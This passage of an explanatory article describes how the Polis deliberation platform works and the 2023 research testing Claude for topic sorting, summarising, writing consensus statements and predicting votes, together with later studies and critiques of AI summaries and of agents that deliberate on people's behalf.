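# Large language models in Polis: the Computational Democracy Project's research and what followed

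## What is Polis, and why did its makers turn to language models?

Polis is an open-source web platform for finding out what a large group thinks about an open question. Participants answer in short statements and vote on each other's statements, and the software groups participants by how they voted. The Computational Democracy Project, a US non-profit, "designs, engineers and maintains" the software, according to its page *Designing Future Democracies*. It also hosts the main public site. Development began in 2012. By 2023 Taiwan, Singapore and Finland had adopted the platform nationally, as Small, Vendrov and colleagues report in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023).

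In a joint paper, the Project and the AI company Anthropic examined whether a large language model (LLM) could do some of the work that Polis leaves to people. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Before the paper, Polis had not used any language technology.

### How a conversation runs

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with a question and a few settings. The question has to be broad. In *Polis*, the paper that sets out the platform's methods, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) advise against narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether to move a meeting, and leading ones, such as whether to ban all guns. "What problems are you facing?" can work well if the participants share a context, such as working for the same company.

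The organiser then writes seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers had written a median of 23 seed statements before voting began. The median conversation ended with 128 statements in all.

A participant sees one statement at a time and clicks agree, disagree or pass. They can stop whenever they like, and they can add their own statements of up to 140 characters. They cannot reply to anyone. The designers left out reply threads because threads make it easier for individuals to drag a discussion off topic. Someone who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a separate alternative for others to vote on. (Both papers by the Polis team call statements "comments".) Participants also cannot choose which statement comes next. A rule known as statement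 routing draws it at random, with better odds for some statements than for others.

### From votes to opinion groups

The votes go into a vote matrix, a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. An agree counts as 1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells stay empty because few people see every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out participants who have voted fewer than seven times, because they would otherwise clump together in the middle of the results.

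Polis then uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for reducing data with many dimensions to a few, to plot participants in two dimensions. In a conversation with 98 statements, each participant is a point in a 98-dimensional space. PCA finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Polis plots everyone on those two axes, so people who voted alike end up close together. It then moves people with few votes outwards, multiplying their distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 statements out of 100 moves to twice the distance from the centre. Small and colleagues themselves called this treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc" in 2021.

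Flattening the votes into a two-dimensional map loses much of the variance in them. In 2015 organisers in Taiwan used Polis to ask how the country should deal with Uber, and close to 2,000 people took part. The first axis, which ran from opponents of Uber to its supporters, captured 22% of the variance. The second, which seemed to track attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%.

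Polis then divides the points on the map into opinion groups by k-means clustering. The algorithm places one centre on the map for each group, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its participants, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer participants are to their own group than to the others. The display changes only after a new number has scored best four times in a row, which keeps it from flickering as votes come in.

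Polis's search for the number of groups starts at two, so it cannot conclude that a public forms a single group. Polis reported exactly two groups in about 75% of the conversations for which Gelauff had a count. The result also depends on earlier calculations, because each one begins where the previous one stopped. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, it differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily better, but an organiser's claim that a town "has two camps" reflects a setting of the software as well as the town itself.

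### Group-informed consensus

At the end an automated report lists the statements that set each opinion group apart, and those with support across the groups. For the latter Polis uses a score called group-informed consensus. The software first estimates, for each group, how likely a member is to agree with the statement:

agreement in a group = (1 + agrees in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

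The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. A group that has not voted gets an estimate of one half. Passes count as votes, so they lower the estimate too. The score is the product of all the groups' estimates.

Suppose a conversation has one group of 100 voters and another of 10, and everybody votes on two statements, X and Y.

| | Agrees among 100 | Agrees among 10 | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus |
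|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90 | 8 | 98 of 110, or 89% | 91/102 × 9/12 ≈ 0.67 |
| Statement Y | 100 | 1 | 101 of 110, or 92% | 101/102 × 2/12 ≈ 0.17 |

Y gets more agree votes in total, but X has a much higher group score. Only one of the ten people in the small group agreed with Y, and because the score is a product, one low figure makes the whole score low. Group size doesn't affect the score, so the ten voters count as much as the hundred. Small and colleagues chose this measure to protect minorities from a "tyranny of the majority".

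That protection depends on the grouping. If the clustering had put all 110 people in one group, Y would again have scored higher, at 0.91 against 0.88. Scores also cannot be compared between conversations with different numbers of groups, because a statement with no votes gets 1/4 with two groups and 1/32 with five.

Polis finds the statements that distinguish a group by dividing the estimate for that group by the estimate for everyone else and checking that the difference is statistically significant. For the larger group in the example, the ratio is about 6 for Y and about 1.2 for X, so Y would be a good candidate for the list of statements typical of that group.

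The same kind of estimate, taken over all participants at once, enters into statement routing. The 2021 formula for a statement's priority is

priority = [agree share × (1 − pass share) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

where E is larger for statements that help to place people on the map, and N is the number of votes so far. The last factor is 9 for a brand-new statement and sinks towards 1 as votes arrive, which gives newcomers a chance to be seen. Agreement and disagreement do not count equally. After ten votes, Gelauff calculates, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejected, if E is the same for both. (A bug switched the weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, and every statement then had the same odds.)

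### The work left to people

This procedure does not use the meaning of the statements. When the developers built Polis, around 2012, they did not trust existing language processing to capture nuance in very short texts. Simple, well-known statistics gave more robust results that were also easier to explain. This choice allowed the platform to work in Traditional Chinese in Taiwan without any changes, but it also meant that only a person could tell what the votes were about.

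The most labor-intensive step comes last, when somebody has to work out what each opinion group believes and write it up for a general reader. This takes skill with data and words, and knowledge of both Polis and the subject. The automated report stays close to the raw data, and Small and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was no use to, say, a mayor without "dozens of hours" of human analysis. That figure is the developers' own estimate from experience, and they give no breakdown of it.

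Around 90% of participants vote but never write a statement, so the organiser's opening "seed" statements can strongly shape the terms of the discussion. To write a fair set, the organiser has to anticipate the main positions before anybody has expressed them.

Organisers also moderate statements for as long as the conversation is open. Under the strict setting, a new statement stays hidden until a moderator accepts it. Under the permissive setting, it appears at once and a moderator can remove it later. About half of the conversations in Gelauff's sample used the strict setting. In the Uber conversation, about 100 people wrote nearly 200 statements, and moderators kept 98 after removing those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Across Gelauff's sample, organisers rejected about 45% of participants' statements, although the rate in the median conversation was much lower.

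Duplicates take up the most moderation time, according to Small and colleagues, because a moderator has to compare each new statement with every earlier one. The conversation they later used as test data had 609 statements, which makes about 185,000 pairs. The line between a duplicate and a useful rewording is not clear, so two moderators may well decide differently. If duplicates are left in, participants tire of them, and an issue with many near-identical statements gets extra weight in the PCA.

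By 2023 the developers believed that LLMs were good enough for these chores, unlike earlier language technology. The chores all consist of reading and writing short texts, which the new models did well.

### The Bowling Green conversation

Most of the experiments used votes and statements from a conversation held five years earlier in Bowling Green, Kentucky, a city of about 65,000 people. Sergent (2018) announced it in the local Daily News article *First-ever civic assembly gives residents chance to be heard* as a "virtual town hall" run by the paper and the American Assembly at Columbia University. The conversation opened on 4 February 2018, with public meetings planned for later that month. The question was what should change in Bowling Green and the surrounding Warren County to make the area "a better place to live, work and spend time".

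*Civic Assembly reveals consensus on many issues* (Bowling Green Daily News, 2018) gives a final count of 2,026 participants over 11 days, 403 of whom wrote statements. Participants cast 225,460 votes on 609 statements, an average of 111 each. Roughly 3% of the town's population took part. Small and colleagues put the usual turnout for a deliberative exercise in such a town at 0.1% to 0.3%.

The Bowling Green conversation provides unusually rich test data. The median conversation in Gelauff's sample collected about 33 votes per participant, less than a third of the Bowling Green figure. One in five Bowling Green participants wrote something, about double the share the developers normally see. Even so, about 82% of the cells in the vote matrix were empty. The participants were also volunteers who joined through a newspaper, so they were not a representative sample of the county.

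Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, one more socially progressive than the other, but the organisers were more struck by how little divided them. Calls for better traffic flow or more competitive cable prices drew only 2% to 3% disagreement, and Sam Ford, who helped run the project, told the Bowling Green Daily News that big divides had appeared on only "a small number of issues". The format may explain some of this agreement. About 82% of the statements in Gelauff's sample drew more agreement than disagreement, and the routing rule that favours popular statements came into use in January 2018, just before Bowling Green voted. Gelauff could not determine how much of the agreement the rule accounts for.

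### The 2023 paper

Nine people wrote the paper on testing Claude, Anthropic's language model, with these data. Six of them, including Colin Megill and the lead author, Christopher Small, belonged to the Computational Democracy Project. The other three, Ivan Vendrov, Esin Durmus and Deep Ganguli, worked at Anthropic, so the company helped design and judge the tests of its own model. The team used versions of Claude from March and June 2023.

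Small and colleagues list six possible uses of an LLM in Polis, in order from the most feasible and least risky to the most speculative and most risky:

1. Topic modelling, which means sorting the statements under a smaller set of topics.
2. Summarising the results in readable reports.
3. Moderating new statements.
4. Routing statements to participants more efficiently.
5. Identifying consensus, including by drafting new statements that all groups might support.
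6. Predicting how a participant would vote on a statement they have not seen.

The six uses are ordered roughly by how much the model comes between the participants and the result. A person can check a topic label against the statements and correct it if it is wrong, but a predicted vote stands in for an opinion that nobody has expressed. The authors ran an experiment on each use except moderation and routing, which they only propose. Throughout, they treat human review of the model's output as a condition of using it.

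They were modest about what the experiments could establish, describing the article's purpose as "more qualitative than quantitative". For topics, summaries and consensus statements, the evidence is a selection of Claude's output and the authors' opinion of it. They published their prompts instead of their code, which relied on an internal version of Claude's programming interface and was hard to share.

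## Can a language model summarise a public conversation faithfully?

### Sorting statements by topic

Small and colleagues started with the use they considered safest, sorting statements by topic. The version of Claude they used in March 2023 could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, a limit called its context window. The Bowling Green conversation was longer than that, so they gave Claude 50 statements at a time and asked it to list the topics. They then asked it to merge the lists into the smallest set of topics that still covered everything.

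Claude returned 23 topics under five headings. "Infrastructure and Development", for example, covered housing, transportation, utilities, historic preservation and urban planning. The authors had not asked for two levels, but thought they would be useful for reports of different lengths. They found that the topics matched what they expected from their own analysis of the conversation and changed little when they reworded the prompts, though they measured neither the match nor the stability.

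Merging the topics lost some of their meaning. Claude's first attempt at a merged list had an entry for the lack of competition in industries such as grocery stores, and another for legalising marijuana. The final version combined these into a single topic, "Competition and legalization issues". That title would puzzle anyone who hadn't read the statements, though an organiser could quickly fix it.

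Another model might have drawn up quite a different list. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food stamps. Each model correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule about 93% to 96% of the time. But when the models named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four chose the same theme for only 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings. When they were given 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up earlier, all four agreed on 30% of comments.

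Changing the model altered the themes more than rewording the prompt did, so we can infer little about other models from the stability the Polis team saw with Claude. Many of these comments made several arguments at once. Polis statements are shorter, so different models' results would probably match more often on Polis data.

### Summaries in batches, then in one pass

The team gave Claude votes as well as text for the summaries. In the first test, each statement came with its total number of agree and disagree votes. Claude summarised a small set of statements in batches and then merged the results. It reported "general agreement" on traffic, public amenities, urban planning and a few other subjects, without saying what people had agreed on.

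The second test replaced the totals with the percentages in each opinion group. The prompt called the more progressive group "Group 0" and the other "Group 1". On the opioid crisis, Claude wrote that Group 1 was divided and that Group 0 "mostly disagreed with comments" about it. That sentence is nearly useless, because a comment about the opioid crisis could call for treatment or for prison. The paper notes the problem and predicts that better prompts will solve it.

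In June 2023 they repeated both tasks with a new version of Claude that had a 100,000-token window. Every statement now fitted into one prompt, along with each group's vote percentages. This time Claude made clear what each side wanted, writing that "Group 0 agreed more on treating addiction as a health issue" and that Group 1 preferred harsher sentences for drug users. In another run, without the topic list, Claude also described differences over immigration, the minimum wage and trust in universities, as well as common ground on bike lanes and the riverfront.

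Small and colleagues called the one-pass results "far superior". They based this on their own reading, without scores, outside readers or a count of errors. They had also switched to a newer model, changed the prompts, and given Claude the whole conversation instead of a small set of statements. The longer context window probably helped, but because they made these changes together, we can't tell how much.

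The later summaries read well, but they contain errors that can only be seen by comparing them with the original statements. The paper prints a few of these statements as examples for a different experiment, and two of them seem to be the sources of lines in the summaries. One participant had written that local schools should help with the pension fund crisis by "learning to live with budget cuts". Claude wrote that Group 1 favoured "schools helping address budget cuts", which loses the point that schools should accept the cuts. According to another statement, university management was more responsible than funding cuts for rising tuition. Claude summarised this as "university mismanagement" being "mostly responsible". The prompt for the first one-pass run also asked Claude to quantify agreement on each topic, but its answer contains no figures.

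### How to catch a bad summary

The authors knew that a model could invent details, leave out opinions or favour one political side. They measured Claude's political leanings in a separate experiment. Automatic tools for detecting invented details existed in 2023, but their results did not always match human readers' judgements.

One remedy is to make the model cite the statements behind each claim, so that the report can show the votes next to it. Jigsaw, a Google unit, later built a summariser along these lines. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, the software picks out points of common ground and disagreement from the votes alone, ignores statements with fewer than 20 votes, and cites the statements the model used. Because the software selects these points by calculation, the model only has to describe them.

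Citations may also make people more receptive to summaries. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle used a tool that summarises comments from council meetings and links to the originals. The share who felt that local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46%. This is encouraging for organisers, but people can also trust a summary that is wrong.

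Small and colleagues also planned to show participants short summaries, each covering one group's view of one topic, and let them say whether each summary was right. Hundreds of people could rate a summary while the conversation was still open, and developers could use the ratings to train the model. Small and colleagues did not try this in the paper.

Their third idea was to have a model score the summary against every statement in turn. It would choose from a five-point scale:

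1. The summary ignores the statement.
2. It has some relevant material but lacks most of the content.
3. It covers the statement substantially but misses something important.
4. It covers most of the statement but lacks some nuance or detail.
5. It covers everything.

An editing program could then highlight the lowest-scoring statements as an analyst writes. The paper demonstrated the method on a summary written by a person, but did not compare the model's scores with human ones.

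### Whose views go missing

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, came closer to testing that scoring idea. They put ten questions to the US public, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and health care, and collected 300 written opinions on each, or 3,000 in all. Five models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Then 4,500 other people each wrote down their own view and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four measures:

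- representativeness, meaning how well it reflected the rater's own view
- informativeness
- neutrality
- policy approval, meaning whether the rater would want policymakers to use it.

They also compared it with a second summary on the same question.

When the researchers asked ordinary language models to predict these ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings never went above 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the mismatch is noise, because only one person rated each item. The raters were also judging whether they felt represented, which is harder to predict than whether a summary covers a given sentence. Still, an organiser shouldn't rely on a model's coverage scores without checking some by hand.

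Zhu and colleagues trained their own small model on the human ratings. It did better, with a correlation of about 0.48, and they used it to grade 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. This is a concern for Polis, where large conversations have many more statements.

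To see whose views the models represented less well, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest on representativeness, compared with 0.001 for groups picked at random. The 0.036 gap is about half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was 0.07.

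The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%. People who felt alone in their view often said fairly common things hesitantly. People with unusual arguments, such as one who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, often didn't know their arguments were unusual. Asking participants whether a summary represents them would therefore not find every missing view.

The trained grader produced all these gaps, and it may have marked some odd opinions down simply because it had seen few like them. The summarising models also had no votes to work from, whereas the Polis prompts told Claude how each group had voted on each statement. (One worry seems unfounded. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the order of the opinions affects the summary, but the researchers' own test of two models found no meaningful effect.)

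The pattern is stronger in a real government consultation. Canada asked the public about its national AI strategy in 2025 and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials processed the responses with several language models, and staff reviewed the work at several stages. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) examined the official six-sentence summaries on two topics, education and trust. He converted the responses and summary sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts on similar subjects close together, and measured the distance from each response to the nearest summary sentence.

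Six responses drawn at random had higher average coverage than the official summaries, at 0.565 against 0.514 on education and 0.579 against 0.533 on trust. The test may overstate the coverage of the random responses, since they share the everyday style of the other responses.

Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% and 15.3% of participants. He counted everyone more than one standard deviation below the average as excluded, which is always about 16% of people in a bell-shaped distribution, so the percentages mean little without knowing who was excluded. The excluded participants included 79% of the people critical of educational technology and 88% of those who distrusted AI and its oversight, but nobody from the group that wrote about workforce skills. The audit cannot separate the models' effect from the staff's, but human review, the safeguard the Polis team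 relied on most, did not prevent the critics from being excluded.

Polis avoids at least one source of unfairness in summaries, because a statement carries no name or occupation unless the participant puts it in the text. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models wrote more than 106,000 summaries of identical public comments attributed to different names and occupations. The models kept less of a comment's meaning when it was attributed to a "street vendor" than to a "financial analyst". Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent.

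Using a larger model does not reliably prevent omissions. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested 13 models on politically mixed news and found that larger models did not consistently write fairer summaries. It may help more to have the model count opinions first. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier work in which larger models covered minority opinions better after working out how common each opinion was, though smaller models often struggled with the counting. Polis has an advantage here because it already has participants' votes.

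### Consensus statements by Claude

Experienced organisers sometimes add a statement to a live conversation to test a hunch about common ground. To see whether Claude could write such statements, Small and colleagues gave it the first summary it had written and asked for new statements "likely to get consensus".

Claude wrote six statements, including one that infrastructure and public amenities "could use continued improvement and investment" and another that "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". Five of the six exceed Polis's 140-character limit.

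Nobody voted on the statements. Testing them properly would have required building the method into the live software, which was beyond the scope of the study. The researchers said only that the statements had the typical "tone and style" of consensus statements they had seen in real conversations. They also expected such statements to bring out common ground sooner, but had no data on that.

Another weakness of the experiment was that its starting summary used total votes, which could not show Claude whether both opinion groups agreed on anything. Polis uses group-informed consensus to avoid this problem, and the authors themselves warned against reverting to majority rule.

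### Connor's critique

*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) makes the fullest case against this experiment. Connor, a linguistic anthropologist at Leiden University, argues that people create consensus by talking to each other, while the makers of Polis treat it as a pattern that already exists in the votes. She describes a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one trial because its leader could see no real connection between the statements Polis had labelled as consensus. She argues that using a language model moves the result even further from the people who supposedly agreed, because the model also writes the words.

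She compares Claude's six statements with the ten from Bowling Green that had the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes. These are some of the closest matches:

| Participants' statement | Agree / disagree | Claude's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| New developments should take account of traffic flow | 656 / 20 | "We should advocate for better urban planning and transportation options" |
| Cable companies need competition, and their price gouging should end | 446 / 14 | "Education and connectivity for all ages matter" |
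| Officials with ties to a project should not vote on it | 509 / 23 | None |

The participants had specific complaints, often about named targets such as property developers, city and county officials, the municipal utility company and Scottsville Road. Only one of the participants' ten statements used "we". Claude's statements are full of "we" and "our", and the actions they call for are usually ones "we" should take. When the government would have to act, as with public amenities, they don't specify who is responsible. Connor thinks Claude's statements portray a "neoliberal" public that looks after itself, whereas the real participants were making demands on their local government.

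She fears that such statements would produce "illusions of consensus". Vague statements could collect many agree votes and leave a group believing it had agreed, when the agreement "lacks any substance that could be turned into action". She also considers that participants might instead dismiss the statements as the written equivalent of lift music.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to another experiment, because Claude had only seen a summary that mentioned agreement on "traffic" without naming a street or company. No model could have identified Scottsville Road from that. Connor points this out, and leaves open whether Claude usually writes this way. The June 2023 version could have worked from all the original statements, but the researchers did not run that test. A newer model given the full text and asked for concrete proposals might do much better.

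The comparison is also lopsided. The ten human statements were selected from several hundred by the votes of about 2,000 people, while Claude's six are first drafts. It would be fairer to compare Claude's statements with human statements picked at random, or to let Claude write several hundred and keep the ten that voters liked best.

Connor also writes that the developers fed the summaries back into Claude instead of adding a human check. That is true of the experiment but underplays their proposal. They said they intended to show participants the summaries for correction, and they meant to put the new statements to a vote.

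A vote would not settle her main objection. A statement with almost no content gives people little to disagree with, so it could score very well in every opinion group. Someone would still have to judge whether a city council could act on it.

Two studies suggest that the vagueness has causes beyond one badly chosen prompt. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and language models on 195 New York Times debates. It found that 65% of the people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3% of the models'. In debates with two clear sides, the models took a strong position 63% of the time and people 76%. *DOCKET* (2026), which had models write comments on proposed US regulations, found that they matched the style and framing of real comments far better than the substance. Both studies asked models to write opinions from scratch, which is harder than drawing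 on hundreds of statements and their votes, but they give some reason to be wary of a draft whose main strength is its tone.

### How much machine text is acceptable?

Connor's worry becomes more serious as the number of such statements grows, because a conversation full of them would look more united than it was. Small and colleagues asked, but did not answer, what share of a conversation a model should be allowed to write, when and how often it should add statements, and whether Polis should show these as often as human ones. They also wanted a way to measure how much the additions influenced people's opinions.

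The authors also thought that participants have a right to know they may be reading machine-written text, and the terms of service for both Claude and GPT required disclosure at the time. But people would probably vote differently on a statement if they knew a machine had written it, which would distort the results. The authors suggested two compromises that would let participants vote before learning whether a person or a model wrote a statement. Polis could announce that a conversation contains machine-written statements and identify them only at the end, or it could reveal the source of each statement straight after the vote.

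## Can a language model predict votes or moderate statements fairly?

### The missing votes

A large Polis conversation can collect thousands of statements, but most participants vote on fewer than 100, so more than 90% of the vote matrix may be empty. The problem is worst in conversations that keep admitting new statements. Gelauff found that the median participant in those conversations voted on 15% of the statements available to them, compared with 93% in conversations with few enough statements to finish.

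Votes are not missing at random. People who participate early miss statements submitted later, and members of one opinion group may vote more than members of another, which skews the overall totals. Polis fills the gaps with average votes, which ignores what is known about each person. Small and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict a participant's next vote from their earlier ones.

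The experiment used a model with 170 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The model had been trained to continue text, but not to act as an assistant like Claude. The prompt listed up to 30 of a participant's most recent votes in a "digital town hall", then gave a new statement and left the vote blank. In the printed example, the participant has disagreed with one statement about school budgets and another about university management. The model has to predict whether that person would agree that officials should rarely be allowed to block constituents on social media.

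The team then checked the model's calibration, or how closely its stated probabilities matched what happened. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of agreement, people agree about 70% of the time. The match was nearly perfect, even at confidence levels of 90% or more, where most of the predictions fell. The team took this as a sign that such models were "already very capable of understanding human opinions".

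### What calibration leaves open

That goes further than the evidence, because the paper gives no accuracy figure and doesn't compare the model with a simpler method. If 70% of all votes are agrees, a program that predicts a 70% chance of agreement every time is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no information about any participant.

The model did more than that, since it was often much more confident. But it may have been recognising popular statements. For Bowling Green's statement about traffic flow and new developments, a model could correctly predict a 97% chance of agreement for each participant without using their past votes.

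The published results imply an accuracy of at least 70%, because more than half of the predictions were right at least 90% of the time and the rest, with two possible answers, should have been right at least half the time. For comparison, the median participant in Gelauff's sample agreed with 61.5% of statements and disagreed with 17.3%. Leaving out passes, which the prompt did not offer, always guessing "agree" for somebody with those shares would be right 78% of the time. The model may well have done better than this, but calibration alone is not enough to establish that.

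Good calibration overall can also hide large errors about a minority. Suppose a model predicts 80% agreement for everyone. Ninety participants belong to a group that agrees 85% of the time, and ten belong to a group that agrees 35% of the time. The average is 80%, so the calibration looks perfect, but the prediction for the small group is off by 45 points. Small and colleagues warned that people who don't fit the usual ideological patterns might be misrepresented, but they published only one calibration plot for all participants. Their concern is realistic, since in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), language models predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive groups best and those of groups at the edges of the political spectrum worst.

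Later studies did include baselines, and their results are mixed:

- *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also used votes in the European Parliament. The model Mistral-Large was right 75.4% of the time, ten points better than guessing each member's vote from their group's usual behaviour. The models still did worse than a rule that assumed each member voted with their group's majority on the motion in question.
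- In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models that received detailed data about individuals predicted their answers with an accuracy of 0.748, against 0.629 for random guessing. The detailed data brought no significant gain in accuracy over demographics alone.
- *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) had better results with models fine-tuned on the policy choices of Brazilian voters. Given two proposals from the same presidential candidate, the models picked the one a person preferred 65% to 77% of the time. Loyalty to a candidate cannot explain that, though some proposals may simply have been more popular.

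*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness with personality questionnaires. Models often had a low average error because they stayed close to a typical answer, so a low average error is poor evidence that a model captures how an individual differs from other people.

A fair test for Polis would also compare the language model with a method that doesn't use one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the usual statistical approach, which infers missing votes from patterns in the observed ones. That approach needs some votes on a statement before it can predict the others well. A language model can use the statement's text, so it is most likely to be useful when nobody has voted on the statement yet.

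### The rule against replacing participants

Small and colleagues were more worried than pleased by their result, because an organiser who can predict votes with a model might stop asking people. They wanted prediction to be used "only to amplify participants' voices, never to replace them", and rejected replacement for both ethical and performance reasons.

One of their arguments is that simulated participants could amplify a model's biases. They also argue that a consultation helps people understand one another, gain confidence as citizens, and sometimes emerge as leaders, and that a simulation has none of these effects. The public might also lose faith in the whole process if it learned that officials were consulting simulations "designed by a very different population". They already saw a step in this direction in Romania, where the government had launched Ion, an AI adviser that gathered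 opinions from social media and reported them to the prime minister.

They did allow simulated conversations for testing new software, training facilitators and forming hypotheses to check with real people. They also suggested using prediction within real conversations, for example to show participants a progress bar of how well Polis could estimate their position. This would replace the count of remaining statements, which can stay at "100+" until participants give up. Prediction could also test a summary, since someone who has read a good one should be able to guess how people voted.

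Filling in missing votes is harder to reconcile with the rule. In a matrix that is 90% empty, the model would supply nine votes for every one that a person cast. The paper proposes safeguards, such as showing raw and inferred totals side by side, adding error margins, or including only predictions with high confidence. But the votes a model can predict confidently probably come disproportionately from people with conventional combinations of views. The paper sets no limit on the share of inferred votes, so it leaves open the point at which amplifying becomes replacing.

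### Agents that deliberate for people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, went a good deal further than filling gaps. Their AI agents interviewed people and then argued on their behalf. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked 746 people in the US to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Everyone tried three processes, in random order and on different topics:

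| Process | What the participant did | Mean satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one model wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. The paper emphasizes that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, but on the scores in the table, the agents closed only about 53%.

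In "direct discussion", participants also talked to machines, and none of them debated with other people. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a human discussion. This is limited support for agents, because participants had just tried them but had to imagine the human discussion.

Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for taking part directly. People seem to want something from participation beyond accurate representation. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Participants also changed their own budgets slightly more after direct discussion, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 with an agent.

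In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents pulled the final budget closer to their person's wishes when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or who had a better one, would therefore have more say than others, which is a problem for equality. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. The Polis team made much the same recommendation three years earlier.

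### Which democratic functions can a model serve?

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that an agent should represent a voter, even if it is perfectly accurate. They judge proposals by six democratic values: equality, authorisation (citizens' control over those who govern), participation, conciliation between competing interests, the transformation of people's preferences, and collective intelligence.

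Their main argument is that a decision procedure has to achieve conciliation, which means giving the losers a reason to accept the result. It should therefore be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. People can't inspect a language model's reasoning the way they can see how a majority vote produced its outcome, and they can't rule out that someone tampered with the model.

People also lose the benefits of participation, since they can't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to software. An agent trained on a survey treats its owner's preferences as fixed. Repeated interviews could keep the agent up to date, but its owner would still miss the experience of changing their mind through contact with an opponent. A population of agents may also lack the variety of thought that makes large groups wise, or the occasional visionary who proposes more than a combination of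 existing views.

Lazar and Manuali would keep models "well clear" of formal decisions. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and argue about it. Models could moderate content, re-rank social media feeds, translate, and help citizens find what they need. They also see a place for forums like Recursive Public, a project that used Polis to set priorities for AI policy, as long as the forums aren't presented as settling disagreements.

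Polis sits awkwardly in this scheme. Its participants cannot reply to each other, so it offers little of the personal contact that the two philosophers value. Most Polis conversations advise a government or organisation and decide nothing, which lowers the stakes of an inferred vote. The transparency argument still has force, though. Anyone with the votes and the opinion groups can recalculate a group-informed consensus score by hand, but not if a language model supplied most of the votes. (Polis already falls short here, because Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data.)

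### How Claude voted in Bowling Green

A model that sorts, summarises or moderates opinions may favour some of them. Polis makes this unusually direct to check, because the model can vote on the same statements as the participants. Small and colleagues showed Claude each Bowling Green statement with the options pass, disagree and agree, and recorded the probability it gave each option. They compared these probabilities with each opinion group's votes.

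Their measure of similarity was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for completely different ones. An invented statement shows how it works:

| | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Similarity to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Group 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Group 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

To compare Claude with Group 0, first average their probabilities, which gives 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1. Then measure how far each of the two is from this average. The formula for Claude is the sum, over the three options, of

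Claude's probability × log₂(Claude's probability / average probability)

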